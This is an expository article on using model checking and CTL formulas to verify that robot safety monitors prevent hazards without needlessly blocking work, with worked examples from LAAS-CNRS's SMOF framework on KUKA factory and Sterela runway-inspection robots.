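# Model checking safety rules for autonomous systems: proving hazards unreachable and finding unnecessary blocking

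## How a model checker tests a set of safety rules

Model checking shows whether a system can ever reach a situation that its designers want to rule out. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of situations and the possible steps between them, and writes the property to be checked as a formula in a formal logic. A program called a model checker then examines every situation that the described system can reach and determines whether the formula holds. Computer scientists developed the technique in the early 1980s for communication protocols and other programs in which several processes run at once. Roboticists have since applied it to the safety rules that supervise autonomous machines, such as "above 2 metres per second, brake".

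A set of safety rules can allow a sequence of events that ends in an accident, or it can prevent accidents but also block the work the machine is meant to do. A model checker can look for both faults in the same model, using different formulas.

### The controller and the monitor

The rules are kept outside the software that drives the machine because that software is hard to verify. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, explains that engineers seldom have a full model of an autonomous controller and that it can face infinitely many scenarios. The software is also non-deterministic, so it can behave differently on different runs in the same situation. Field tests cover only a small sample of these scenarios and behaviours. Masson cites a Knightscope surveillance robot that drove into a toddler at a Silicon Valley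 shopping centre in July 2016, causing a minor injury. The child had fallen to the ground, and the robot did not detect him.

Engineers commonly accept that the controller has faults and add a second, much simpler component, the monitor, which is responsible only for safety. The monitor has its own sensors, computation and access to the brakes or motors. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2014), the source of the two-sided test of robot monitors, assumes that the whole monitoring channel is free of faults and that its sensors are perfect. Builders of a real monitor have to justify that assumption through redundancy and verification, which is far easier for a small component than for a large one. *Safe-ROS* (2025) follows the same pattern, using an independent safety system to oversee an unverified controller on a nuclear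 inspection robot. Its evaluation covers a single requirement, that the robot must stop when it comes too close to an obstacle.

A simple monitor can usually act only in blunt ways, most often by triggering an emergency stop, and stopping is not always safe. Masson cites a study which found that most accidents between people and robots come from the robot crushing someone against an object. A robot that shuts down at that moment keeps the person pinned. *Safe-ROS* adds that a robot may stop in a hazardous place. A rule to stop when in doubt therefore needs checking like any other, even leaving aside lost work.

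The model checker is used only at design time. It analyzes a model of the machine together with its monitor and covers every run that the model allows. When the real machine is running, the monitor checks the current run.

### What the model contains

The monitor represents a robot by a few measurable quantities, called *observations*, such as the speed of the base, the distance to a forbidden area, or whether the arm is folded. The engineer divides the range of each observation at the thresholds that matter for safety, so a continuous speed becomes one of a few classes. A *state* is a combination of one class from each observation. A *transition* is a possible step from one state to the next.

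Machin and colleagues include every physically possible transition in the model and make no assumption about which ones the controller would choose. The method therefore works even when nobody can model the controller. If a hazard is unreachable in this model, it is also unreachable with the actual controller, however sophisticated or faulty that controller is. The engineer then removes steps that cannot happen. For example, speed cannot jump from the lowest class to the highest without passing through the class between them, and position cannot change while the robot stands still. Steps have no fixed duration, so the next state may be a few milliseconds or several minutes later.

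A *safety invariant* is a condition on the observations that must hold at all times, such as "the speed stays below 3 metres per second". Engineers derive invariants from a hazard analysis, which is a systematic review of what could go wrong on a mission. Each invariant sorts the states into three groups:

- A *catastrophic state* violates the invariant. The method treats the damage as irreversible, so in Masson's models no transition leads out of a catastrophic state.
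- A *warning state* does not violate the invariant, but a catastrophic state lies one step away.
- A *safe state* is any other state. Every path from a safe state to a catastrophe passes through a warning state, which gives the monitor its chance to act.

Engineers usually define warning states by setting a margin before the limit. If the limit is 3 metres per second, the engineer may place a second threshold at 2 and treat speeds between the two as a warning. The required width of the margin depends on how fast the machine can accelerate in the worst case and how long the monitor takes to detect the crossing and react. The model checker assumes the margin is wide enough. If it is too narrow, a correct proof about the model does not show that the robot is safe.

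An *intervention* is an action of the monitor that removes some of the possible next states. Its *effect* is the constraint it imposes, for example that the speed does not rise in the next step. Its *preconditions* are the conditions under which the engineer can rely on that effect. For example, a monitor can lock a robot's wheels only if the robot is standing still, and it can stop an arm from extending only if the arm has not already extended. Some preconditions concern the recent past. In Masson's model, the brake works only if the speed has just entered the margin, because a robot that has been in the margin for some time may be just below the limit, where braking comes too late.

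Interventions only remove transitions from the model. A *safety rule* pairs an intervention with the condition that triggers it, and a *strategy* is the full set of rules for one invariant. To test a strategy, the engineer deletes the transitions that its interventions cut and runs the checker on what remains.

### Three formulas

The formulas belong to computation tree logic, or CTL. The name comes from the picture behind it. From any state several next states may be possible, from each of those several more, and the futures spread out like the branches of a tree. A *path* is one complete course of events through the tree. CTL describes the tree with pairs of letters, where one letter is about paths and the other about moments along a path:

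- **A**: on all paths from here.
- **E**: on at least one path from here.
- **G**: at every moment along the path.
- **F**: at some moment along the path, now or later.

AG p therefore means that p holds everywhere the system can go, and EF p means that the system has some way of getting to a state where p holds. Let *cata* stand for "this state is catastrophic" and the sign ¬ for "not". The safety property of a strategy is then

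**AG ¬cata**

On every path and at every moment, the state is not catastrophic.

The safety formula AG ¬cata is too easy to satisfy on its own. It holds for a robot whose brakes never release, because that robot will not exceed a speed limit, enter a forbidden area or run into anything. Machin and colleagues call such a vehicle useless. A designer who chose rules only by this formula would have no reason to prefer rules that let the robot work over rules that keep it parked.

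The remedy is to ask about *permissiveness*, the degree to which a rule set leaves acceptable states available. The designer picks the states that the robot must be able to reach, and for each such state s the checker tests one or both of these formulas:

**EF s** (simple permissiveness)

**AG EF s** (universal permissiveness)

EF s, evaluated at the initial state, means that the robot can reach s from where it starts. AG EF s is stronger because it requires that the robot can still reach s from every state it can get to, including those where the monitor has just intervened. For example, a robot may have an emergency stop that only a person can release. Simple permissiveness holds because the robot can reach all its working states before the stop, but universal permissiveness fails because it cannot reach any of them afterwards.

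Such a design can be deliberate. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a ground vehicle for radiation inspection. Once the dose passes a critical threshold, the vehicle enters an "Emergency Retrieval Mode", where it halts and waits for someone to recover it. No transition leads out of that mode, so by the definition above, no state in which the vehicle moves is universally reachable. Whether this is a defect depends on whether someone can retrieve the vehicle.

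Permissiveness in this sense means that the robot can still do its job, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) distinguish AG EF p from the stronger requirement that p keep recurring on every path. They give the example of a system that can move to a p-state at any time but can also stay in its starting state forever, which satisfies only the first. The weaker requirement is the right one for a monitor, because the controller is responsible for getting the work done and the monitor only has to keep that possible.

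SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework that grew out of this work at LAAS-CNRS, treats every non-catastrophic state as required by default, because a versatile robot can probably carry out its tasks if it can move freely through a wide range of states. This requirement is a rough proxy for the tasks themselves, so SMOF can reject a strategy because it blocks a state that no mission needs.

### How the checker finds the answer

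The computation behind EF s is short enough to do on paper. Lecture slides by Tripakis (2019), in *CTL Model Checking*, set it out as a backward search:

1. Start with the set of states where s holds.
2. Add every state that has a transition into the set.
3. Repeat the addition until a round adds nothing new.

The final set contains exactly the states from which some path leads to s. If the initial state is among them, EF s holds. The search must end because there are finitely many states and every round except the last adds at least one.

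AG p needs no new method because it is equivalent to ¬EF ¬p. That is, p holds in every reachable state exactly when no path leads to a state where p fails. The checker collects the states where p fails and searches backwards from them. AG p holds if this search does not reach the initial state. For the safety formula, the search starts from the catastrophic states.

Checking AG EF s takes two backward searches. The first starts from s and finds every state that can reach s. The second starts from the remaining states, which cannot reach s, and shows whether the system can enter any of them.

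Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, proved that checking time grows in proportion to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the model, counted as states plus transitions. Their program handled models of several hundred states in seconds. One of their examples, a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable line, had 251 states. Each added observation multiplies the number of states, so ten observations with three classes each make 59,049 combinations. Later checkers reduce this problem considerably by storing large sets of states compactly instead of listing them one by one, but the growth is still a reason to keep models small. Machin and colleagues build a separate model for each safety invariant, mainly so that a person can read it and judge whether it is right.

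When a formula fails, the checker tries to return a *counterexample*, a path through the model that violates the formula. For AG ¬cata, this path runs from the initial state to a catastrophe, and it is finite and has no loops (TU Graz slides, 2023). The path is more useful to a monitor's designer than the verdict alone because it shows one way the accident can happen, and the last state before the catastrophe is a natural place to intervene.

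Failures of permissiveness are harder to interpret. If AG EF s fails, the checker can still show a path to a state from which s cannot be reached. If EF s fails, the checker has no comparable path to show, because a single path cannot demonstrate that every path misses s. The engineer learns that the strategy blocks s but not which rule causes this. If EF s holds and the engineer wants to see how the robot gets to s, they can check the negation of the formula, a trick described for the model checker NuSMV in a lecture from Harvey Mudd College. The negation is false, and its counterexample is a path to s.

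### A speed limit worked by hand

Masson's simplest invariant is that a robot must stay below a maximum speed. With the figures that Machin and colleagues use to illustrate their definitions, the limit is 3 metres per second and the monitor may act from 2. The single observation v has three values:

- v = 0: the speed is below 2 metres per second, which is the safe state and also the initial one.
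- v = 1: the speed is within the margin, from 2 up to 3. This is the warning state.
- v = 2: the speed is 3 or more, the catastrophic state.

Speed changes by at most one class per step, so without a monitor the robot can go from 0 to 0 or 1, and from 1 to 0, 1 or 2. Once at 2 it stays there, because a catastrophe is final. The only intervention is a brake, which prevents v from increasing in the next step. The following table gives the transitions that remain under three rule sets, with the checker's verdicts.

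| Rule set | Next states from v = 0 | Next states from v = 1 | AG ¬cata | EF (v = 1) | AG EF (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | fails | holds | fails |
| Brake when v = 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | holds | holds | holds |
| Brake always | 0 | 0, 1 | holds | fails | fails |

With no rule, the search for catastrophes starts from the set {2}. State 1 has a transition to 2, so the set grows to {1, 2}. State 0 has a transition to 1, so the set becomes {0, 1, 2}, and there is nothing left to add. The set contains the initial state, so a catastrophe is reachable and AG ¬cata fails. The counterexample is 0, 1, 2, in which the robot speeds up into the margin and then past the limit. Universal permissiveness also fails, even though nothing is blocked, because the robot can enter state 2 and no other state is reachable from there. In any model where catastrophes are final, universal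 permissiveness for even one non-catastrophic state implies safety. Simple permissiveness does not imply safety, as this row of the table shows.

*Brake when v = 1.* The brake removes the transition from 1 to 2. The backward search from {2} now finds no new states, and the initial state is outside the set, so AG ¬cata holds. For permissiveness, the search from {1} adds state 0 and ends with {0, 1}. The only state outside this set is 2, which the robot can no longer enter, so AG EF (v = 1) holds. The same calculation for v = 0 shows that AG EF (v = 0) holds. The robot can enter the margin only from state 0, so a monitor that brakes on entry always meets the brake's precondition and brakes in time.

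The *brake always* rule set also applies the brake in state 0, which removes the transition from 0 to 1. Catastrophe is unreachable, so AG ¬cata holds, as it did for the previous rule set, and the rules are safe. However, the backward search from {1} finds no state other than 1 with a transition into the set. The result doesn't include the initial state, so EF (v = 1) fails, which means the rule set blocks.

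Blocking is unnecessary if the task could have gone ahead without making a hazard reachable. A failed permissiveness formula does not prove this, because for some hazards the monitor cannot avoid blocking some acceptable states. To prove it, we need another strategy that is safe and keeps the blocked state available. Here, the rules block v = 1 unnecessarily, because the previous rule set uses the same brake, is just as safe, and leaves v = 1 available.

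The example also shows that the choice of classes matters, because the checker can report only the losses that the model has states for. The class v = 0 covers every speed below 2 metres per second, so a rule that never released the brakes would get the same verdicts as one that held the robot to a brisk walking pace. If a designer listed v = 0 as the only required state, the permanently braked robot would pass every test, since it never leaves v = 0. Splitting that class into "standing" and "moving slowly" solves the problem, because permanent braking then blocks "moving slowly".

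Modelling mistakes affect safety proofs and permissiveness results differently. If the engineer forgets a physical constraint, the model may contain transitions the real robot could never make. Machin and colleagues point out that a safety proof remains valid in this case, because if no catastrophe is reachable with the extra transitions, none is reachable without them. A permissiveness result is no longer reliable, because the path to a required state may run through one of the impossible transitions. For example, if a model omits the link between speed and position, a parked robot can change position without moving, and the checker will count its next task as reachable. Missing transitions can make a safety proof unreliable, because a safety formula may hold only because the model lacks the behaviour that would violate it.

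### From the 2014 paper to SMOF

Supervisor synthesis, an older body of work, directly computes the least restrictive supervisor. Machin and colleagues also wanted to avoid unnecessary restrictions, but they objected that synthesis gives the user no say in which states matter most. They write permissiveness as a separate CTL formula for each state, so the user can drop the formula for one state and keep it for the others.

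Their paper had a third grade of permissiveness above the other two. *Continuous* reachability requires that the robot can reach s from anywhere and can then stay there as long as it likes. In CTL this is AG EF (s ∧ EG s), where ∧ means "and". In the speed example, whether the robot can stay in the margin at v = 1 depends on the kind of brake. A brake that only prevents an increase in speed lets it stay. The brake in the 2014 paper forces the speed down a class at every step, so the robot can pass through v = 1 but can't work there. Masson's account of SMOF keeps only the simple and universal grades.

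*SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) presents the method as a full framework. It runs on NuSMV, and a template supplies most of the model. For the speed limit, the user writes three declarations: the range and starting value of v, the catastrophic state (v = 2), and the brake with its precondition and effect. The tool works out the warning states and generates the permissiveness formulas for every non-catastrophic state. LAAS-CNRS says that writing and checking rules by hand in NuSMV can be tedious and error-prone, so SMOF also searches for strategies automatically. For the speed limit, it finds exactly one, which is to brake whenever v = 1.

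## A factory robot whose arm must not extend at speed

Many hazards depend on two quantities at once, and a rule against the dangerous combination may also prevent harmless ones. LAAS-CNRS ran into this problem while studying a factory robot from the German company KUKA in SAPHARI, a European project on safe physical interaction between people and robots. The robot is a mobile platform with an articulated arm that ends in a gripper. It shares its workspace with people, and it picks up boxes of parts and places them on shelves, on work stations or on its own base for transport.

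### Thirteen invariants, seven for the monitor

The invariants come from HAZOP-UML, a hazard analysis method. Engineers draw each task as a diagram of messages and actions, then apply guide words such as "no" or "later" to every element and record what could go wrong. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) shows a few lines of the analysis for taking a box from a shelf. In one, the robot presents its gripper late, when the user is no longer paying attention, and the gripper hits them. In another, the arm's trajectory does not keep the box level, and parts fall on a person. The engineers rated the collision serious and the falling parts moderate.

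The analysis produced 100 lines with a severity above zero, and the engineers derived 13 safety invariants from the analysis. According to Masson, the monitor could handle seven of them. A monitor can handle only hazards it has some means of stopping, so other safety measures have to cover the remaining six.

One of the seven invariants is that the arm must not extend beyond the platform while the platform drives faster than a set limit. Machin and colleagues explain that the platform avoids collisions using only a sensor that measures the distance from its base to obstacles, so an arm that sticks out can hit a person even when the base has enough room. The engineers tolerate an extended arm when the platform moves very slowly.

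### The arm invariant, transition by transition

Masson's model has two observations. The speed s is 0 below the margin, 1 within the margin, and 2 at or above the limit. The arm position a is 0 when the arm is folded over the platform and 1 when it extends beyond the platform. This gives six states, each written as two digits with the speed first, so 20 means high speed with a folded arm. The only catastrophic state is 21, and the robot starts in 00.

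In each step, the speed can change by at most one class, the arm can fold or extend, and both observations may change together. The warning states are therefore 10, 11 and 20. State 10 is included because the robot might accelerate and extend its arm in the same step.

At first the monitor has only the brake from the speed-limit example, which keeps the speed class from rising if it engages just as the speed enters the margin. A second intervention, added later, blocks a folded arm from extending but has no effect on an arm that is already extended. The table lists every possible next state without a monitor and under two strategies.

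| State | Speed and arm | No monitor | Brake in 10 and 11 | Brake in 11, block arm in 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | low, folded | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| 01 | low, extended | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| 10 | margin, folded | 00, 01, 10, 11, 20, 21 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 10, 20 |
| 11 | margin, extended | 00, 01, 10, 11, 20, 21 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
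| 20 | high, folded | 10, 11, 20, 21 | 10, 11, 20, 21 | 10, 20 |
| 21 | high, extended | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Under the strategy that uses only the brake, the backward search for catastrophes starts from {21} and adds 20, because the arm can still extend there. No other state has a transition into 20 or 21, so the search stops at {20, 21}. The initial state 00 is outside this set, so AG ¬cata holds. The search for paths to 20 finds only 20 itself, so EF (s = 2 ∧ a = 0) fails, which means the robot can never drive fast, even with its arm folded.

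A monitor that can only brake cannot avoid this loss. Once the robot is in state 20, the arm can extend in a single step, and braking does not prevent that. The monitor therefore has to keep the robot out of state 20. SMOF requires every non-catastrophic state to be reachable, so it reports that no strategy exists.

The arm block removes the dangerous step from 20 directly, so the robot can drive fast with its arm folded. In the last column, no state except 21 has a transition to 21, which proves safety. Permissiveness can be checked by following one loop:

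00 → 10 → 20 → 10 → 00 → 01 → 11 → 01 → 00

Every transition in this loop appears in the last column, and the loop visits all five non-catastrophic states. The robot can therefore get from any of these states to any other, so universal permissiveness holds for all five. This is the only strategy SMOF finds.

The strategy that combines two interventions removes seven of the 24 transitions that leave non-catastrophic states, whereas the brake alone removes only four. But the brake removes both transitions into state 20, while the combined strategy leaves at least one way into and out of every state the robot may need. The number of transitions a strategy removes is therefore a poor measure of how much it blocks.

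Blocking the arm in state 10 also keeps the monitor from braking too late. If the monitor blocked the arm only in 20, the robot could enter the margin with its arm folded, stay there for a while, and then extend the arm. The monitor would brake only at that point, possibly too late. With the arm blocked in 10, the robot can enter 11 only from low speed, so the brake always engages in time.

The loop changes only one observation at a time. This matters for the permissiveness result because Machin and colleagues' permissiveness check ignores *diagonal* transitions, in which two independent observations change simultaneously. They consider these transitions possible but very unlikely, and a robot should not depend on a coincidence to reach the states it needs. Their safety check does include diagonal transitions, because even an unlikely one could lead to an accident.

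### The same hazard with rules written by hand

A recent experiment with a similar robot shows what can go wrong without a reachability check. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, attached a monitor to a simulated mobile platform with an arm and gripper. Separate software packages control driving and arm movement, and neither takes the other's state fully into account. The monitor intercepts requests to these packages and enforces three rules:

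- It accepts a request to drive only if the arm is stowed or in a compact carrying pose.
- It rejects new arm movements while the robot is driving to a destination.
- It rejects requests to open the gripper during the same period.

Without the monitor, the arm moved while the robot was driving in one scenario, and in the other the robot dropped a box after two metres of a five-metre trip. With the monitor, the requests to move the arm and drop the box both failed, and the robot continued to its destination. Paltrinieri and Ferrando note that these two scenarios are not an exhaustive test.

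These rules restrict requests, but the hazard is a state of the robot, so the rules can fail to prevent it. Suppose the robot is parked and accepts a request to extend its arm. A request to drive arrives before the arm has left its stowed pose, so the monitor accepts that too. The arm then extends while the robot drives. Each request complied with the rules when it arrived, and no rule stops a movement already under way. If a model included the arm's position and the platform's motion, a model checker would return this sequence as a counterexample to AG ¬cata.

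The rules may also block more than necessary. They reject every new arm movement during a trip, however slowly the robot is moving, whereas the KUKA strategy allows an extended arm at low speed. Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested whether permitted driving requests went through, but they did not check which combinations of speed and arm position remain reachable.

### How SMOF searches for a strategy

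The KUKA model has six states, so an engineer can find the strategy by studying a drawing of it. Machin and colleagues developed two methods for models that are harder to read, and both use NuSMV.

In the *interactive* method, the engineer builds the strategy one rule at a time. The checker returns a path to a catastrophe, and the engineer selects a state on that path, normally the last one before the catastrophe. The checker then tests each available intervention i in that state with the formula

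**i → (precondition ∧ AX ¬cata)**

AX means "in every possible next state". An intervention passes if its precondition holds and no next state is catastrophic. Finding the rules for the arm invariant took three rounds. The first path went through state 11, where only the brake passed. The next two went through states 10 and 20, where both the brake and the arm block passed, and Machin and colleagues chose the arm block because it did not reduce permissiveness. After the third rule was added, the checker found no path to a catastrophe.

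The *automatic* method, which SMOF uses, explores combinations of rules with a branch-and-bound algorithm, a search that discards whole groups of candidates as soon as it can rule them out. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* and the slides by Masson and colleagues describe its main parts:

1. The tool identifies the warning states.
2. It arranges the possible strategies as a tree. Each level of the tree stands for one warning state, and each branch at that level assigns a combination of interventions to that state. A path from the top to the bottom is a complete strategy.
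3. As it moves down the tree, it adds the chosen rules to the model and calls NuSMV to test the result.
4. If a choice is unsafe or not permissive, the tool cuts the branch and skips every strategy below it.
5. If a complete strategy is both safe and permissive, the tool saves it.

With two interventions, each warning state has four options: do nothing, brake, block the arm, or do both. Three warning states give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 complete strategies. In general, k interventions and n warning states give 2^(k × n) strategies. This growth becomes a serious obstacle in larger models.

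For the arm, cutting branches leaves very little to examine. Take the warning states in the order 11, 10, 20:

- **State 11.** The arm is already out, so blocking it is impossible. Doing nothing leaves a transition to 21. Only the brake remains.
- **State 10.** Doing nothing again leaves a transition to 21. Braking, with or without the arm block, makes 20 unreachable. Only the arm block remains.
- **State 20.** The brake has no effect because the speed is already above the margin. The arm block is necessary, and adding the brake to it would achieve nothing.

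This search covers four options at each of three levels, 12 in all, and finds the single strategy. Searches on the arm and gripper models each took less than half a second on a laptop processor.

A cut is valid only if no later rule could repair the fault. Later rules cannot restore permissiveness, because interventions only remove transitions and so cannot make an unreachable required state reachable again. They also cannot repair an unsafe choice without failing SMOF's default permissiveness check. If the monitor does nothing in state 10, a rule elsewhere could still prevent the accident by keeping the robot out of that state, but that rule would fail the check because state 10 is non-catastrophic.

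If a search examines or validly rules out every branch and finds no strategy, it proves that none exists for the model, interventions and permissiveness requirements that the engineer supplied. Changing any of these may produce a solution, as adding the arm block did.

The tool by Machin, Dufossé and Masson (2015) lets users set how complete the search is and whether it returns only *minimal* strategies, which contain no useless interventions. By default, it returns only minimal ones. This default does not affect a proof that no solution exists, because removing the useless interventions from any safe and permissive strategy leaves a minimal one. An incomplete search can miss a solution, so an empty result from it does not prove that none exists.

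The number of strategies also depends on how the engineer models the interventions. The automatic method of 2014 found three strategies for the arm, because the brake in that model worked at any speed and forced the speed down a class at each step. All three brake in state 11 and block the arm in state 10. They differ in state 20, where the monitor can block the arm, brake, or do both. Machin and colleagues chose the strategy that only blocks the arm there, since it lets the robot keep driving fast indefinitely.

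Once the tool has found a strategy, someone must transfer it correctly to the monitor. The slides by Masson and colleagues show a strategy that brakes the robot when its arm is folded and locks the arm when it is extended. The same slide defines the lock as working only on a folded arm, so the names of the two interventions appear to be swapped. A monitor programmed from this slide would not stop the robot from accelerating with its arm extended.

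LAAS-CNRS also tried to compute strategies by treating the problem as a game. One player, the monitor, can remove some transitions. The other represents the controller and the environment, and can take any transition that remains. A winning strategy for the monitor keeps the system safe and able to work whatever the other player does. *Model-checking and Game Theory for the Synthesis of Safety Rules* (Machin, Dufossé and colleagues, 2015) compared the NuSMV search with a program that solves this game using the tool UPPAAL-TIGA. The game version required engineers to reformulate the model, and LAAS-CNRS dropped it because of its performance.

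### The gripped box that must not tilt

The boxes that the KUKA robot carries are open at the top, so parts may fall out if the gripper tilts too far. The invariant is that a gripped box must not tilt beyond an angle α₀. The model divides the angle into low, within the margin, and beyond α₀. The gripper can be open, closed and empty, or closed on a box. In the catastrophic state, the gripper holds a box at an angle beyond α₀. At first, the monitor could only stop the arm from rotating.

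SMOF found no strategy for this invariant either, but for a different reason. An engineer can investigate such a failure by removing all permissiveness requirements and rerunning the search. For the arm, this produces the brake-only strategy, which shows that safety was possible and that the permissiveness requirements were the obstacle. The search still finds no strategy for the gripped box.

The accident that the monitor cannot prevent begins with an empty gripper. The robot tilts the gripper beyond α₀, which is harmless, then opens it and closes it on a box. In the last state before the catastrophe, the gripper is open and already tilted too far. Stopping the rotation then doesn't help, because the catastrophe occurs when the gripper closes on the box. The monitor cannot act earlier because SMOF places interventions only in warning states, which are one step from the catastrophe. A closed,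 empty gripper is still two steps away, since it has to open before it can take a box.

Masson describes two repairs. One weakens the invariant so that it applies only outside the storage area. KUKA told the researchers that parts falling inside the storage area were not very dangerous, because they would fall from a low height. With this change, the monitor needs no new equipment. However, a robot can satisfy the new invariant and still spill parts in the storage area, so a successful check no longer gives assurance about those accidents. The case for accepting them depends on KUKA's judgement of the danger, which the model checker cannot test.

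The other repair keeps the original invariant and gives the monitor a lock that prevents the gripper from closing. SMOF then finds a single strategy, which stops the arm's rotation when the gripper holds a box and locks the gripper when the arm is tilted. The robot can still tilt its arm with the gripper empty, but it cannot pick up a box while the arm is tilted. In another published run with the lock, SMOF's default permissiveness requirement still ruled out every strategy. The search succeeded only after the researchers narrowed the requirement to what the robot needs to carry a box at a low angle.

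### What each repair costs

Adding an intervention takes only a few lines in the model but can be expensive on the robot. Masson lists three possible sources of cost: new actuators, work to make existing actuators reliable enough, and new safety software that must itself be reliable. The KUKA gripper can already open and close, so most of the cost of a lock would probably come from making it reliable. For this reason, Machin and colleagues recommend exploring strategies early in the design. Engineers can then try many interventions in the model and build only those that prove useful.

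Weakening an invariant is cheaper, but Masson considers it undesirable because it reduces the safety of the whole system. For the gripped box, the lock is the better choice if KUKA can afford it, since it prevents spills everywhere. For the arm, no one proposed weakening safety, because the brake already made the robot safe. The choice was between paying for the arm block and losing high speed, which the robot may not need for its tasks.

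Machin and colleagues found another kind of repair for a related hazard, in which boxes slide off the robot's base when it drives too fast. The monitor can observe the speed and whether a box is on the base, but it can only intervene by braking. Since a box could appear at any moment, the monitor has to enforce the lower speed limit even when the base is empty. The researchers considered this restriction unacceptable, and SMOF found no strategy that avoided it.

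They then used the robot's service rules, under which only its own arm may place a box on the base. They extended the model with the gripper's position, two interventions that prevent the gripper from opening or closing, and a constraint that a box can reach the base only from the gripper. The robot could now drive fast with an empty base, as long as its gripper was not holding a box. The search returned 32 strategies, including one that needed only the brake.

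The brake-only strategy needs no new means of intervention and leaves the invariant unchanged, but the safety proof now depends on people following the service rules. The proof does not cover a worker who puts a box on the robot's base by hand while the robot is driving fast.

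## A runway robot that must pass close to lamps

The KUKA robot can do most of its work well away from the limits that its monitor guards, but a robot from the French company Sterela cannot. It measures the brightness of airport runway lights by driving alongside each lamp while a sensor passes 15 to 20 centimetres above it. A monitor that prevents collisions classifies this position as one step from an accident.

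LAAS-CNRS worked on the robot with Sterela in the European project CPSE-Labs, while parts of the design were still undecided. Masson describes the case from the hazard analysis to the final check of all the rules together.

The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends that airports measure their lights every month with a certified device. If the lights are too dim, the airfield must close to traffic. People currently take these measurements, usually between 1 and 4 in the morning, and repeated exposure to bright lamps in the dark can strain their eyes. Sterela's prototype robot is a four-wheel-drive platform with a light sensor on a support that sticks out to one side. The sensor moves at up to 1.4 metres per second. An operator with a tablet supervises from the end of the runway but cannot see the robot. According to the OSMOSIS paper, which describes a simulation environment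 inspired by the same experiment, no robots have been authorised on airports because of safety concerns.

### From 1,623 deviations to four invariants

The analysis began with HAZOP-UML, the method that also produced the KUKA invariants. UML stands for Unified Modeling Language, a standard notation for drawing how a system behaves. The engineers drew five diagrams of the robot's missions, containing 47 messages between operator and robot. They also listed 24 conditions that must hold before, during or after a task. In a normal mission, the operator loads a map, selects a runway and starts the robot. The robot drives to the runway, follows the line of lights along one side, turns round, follows the other side and returns to base.

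The engineers then combined each message and condition with guide words. "Other than", applied to the message "load map", means that the operator loads the wrong map, and the robot may plan a route through a prohibited area. The same guide word applied to "move to runway 1" means that the robot goes to a different runway, where planes may be landing. "No", applied to "follow the line", means that the robot drifts off its line and may hit a lamp.

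This procedure generated 1,623 deviations, about 23 for each message or condition. The engineers interpreted 226 of them and gave 97 a severity above zero. Those 97 came down to ten hazards, and the monitor could address only four:

- The robot moves at a dangerous speed.
- Nobody can free the runway in an emergency.
- The robot enters an unauthorised zone.
- The robot collides with an obstacle.

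Five of the other six hazards are covered by operating rules that people must follow. For example, the control tower has to confirm that a runway is closed before the robot goes there. Preventing the sixth, debris falling onto the runway, depends on the robot's mechanical structure being sound. A proof about the monitor therefore covers less than half of the listed hazards.

The list was not entirely settled. LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* gives five invariants for the same robot, including one that forbids falling, whereas Masson covers falls during loading and unloading with an operating rule.

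The speed hazard uses the same three-state model and rule as the speed limit described earlier. The robot must brake as soon as its speed enters the margin.

### Turning a hazard into something observable

"Nobody can free the runway" is a serious hazard because a plane may need to land at short notice. No sensor can measure this hazard, so the engineers had to find a measurable condition to use instead.

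Their first idea was an evacuation procedure, in which the robot would drive itself off the runway, but the hazard analysis revealed problems with it. To rely on it, Sterela would have to certify everything the robot needs for the drive, including its navigation, sensors, motors and battery. The robot cannot measure its battery charge precisely, so it might run out of power halfway.

The engineers decided that the operator should fetch the robot instead. This requires much less of the robot, because the operator only needs to know where it is. The invariant became "the location of the robot must be known at any time".

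The robot regularly transmits its position, and the engineers assumed that the transmitted data are correct. The operator can then lose track of the robot only if communication fails and the robot moves, because the last transmitted position remains valid while the robot stays still. The final invariant is therefore that the robot must not move if communication is not operational. The monitor can observe the time since contact was lost and whether the robot is moving. Its only intervention is a full stop, and SMOF found one strategy, which is to trigger the stop as soon as communication is lost.

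LAAS-CNRS's project page has a looser version of the invariant, in which the robot must not travel *a long distance* without communication. This version would allow a brief loss of signal, but the operator would then have an area to search instead of a point.

The model checker can verify the rule against the final invariant, but not whether that invariant still captures the original hazard. For example, an operator may know where the robot is and still not reach it before the plane arrives. Masson says that no method exists for reformulating a hazard as an invariant in this way and that it relies on the engineer's expertise.

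### A safe stop that strands the robot

Some parts of an airfield are permanently off limits to the robot. For this invariant, the monitor observes whether the robot is far from, close to or inside the prohibited zone, and whether its speed is zero. Being inside the zone is catastrophic. The monitor needs the speed because a robot that stays at a constant distance from the zone may be driving parallel to the boundary.

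The only available intervention is again the full stop, which works if the robot has just crossed the threshold from far to close. SMOF reported that no strategy existed, even though the obvious rule is to stop whenever the robot is close.

The reason appears if one follows the robot into the margin:

1. The robot is far from the zone and moving.
2. It crosses the threshold, so it is now close and moving. The monitor triggers the full stop.
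3. The robot is close and stationary. It is still close, so the rule still applies and keeps it stationary. Because it is stationary, it stays close.

No transition leads out of the last state. The rule is safe because the robot never enters the zone, but universal permissiveness fails for three of the four non-catastrophic states. Once the robot has stopped near the zone, it can no longer move there, and it can no longer be far from the zone, whether moving or stationary. It can always reach the fourth state, stationary near the zone, but it cannot leave it.

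Simple permissiveness holds because the robot can reach all four states from its starting position. When the researchers required only simple permissiveness, SMOF returned the expected rule. But this change lowers the requirement for every state at once, and the engineer cannot tell from SMOF's output which states the robot can no longer reach after an intervention.

This result means the operator has to walk along the runway in the dark, move the robot to permitted ground and restart it. The operator needs the robot's transmitted position to find it, so in practice this rule depends on the communication rule.

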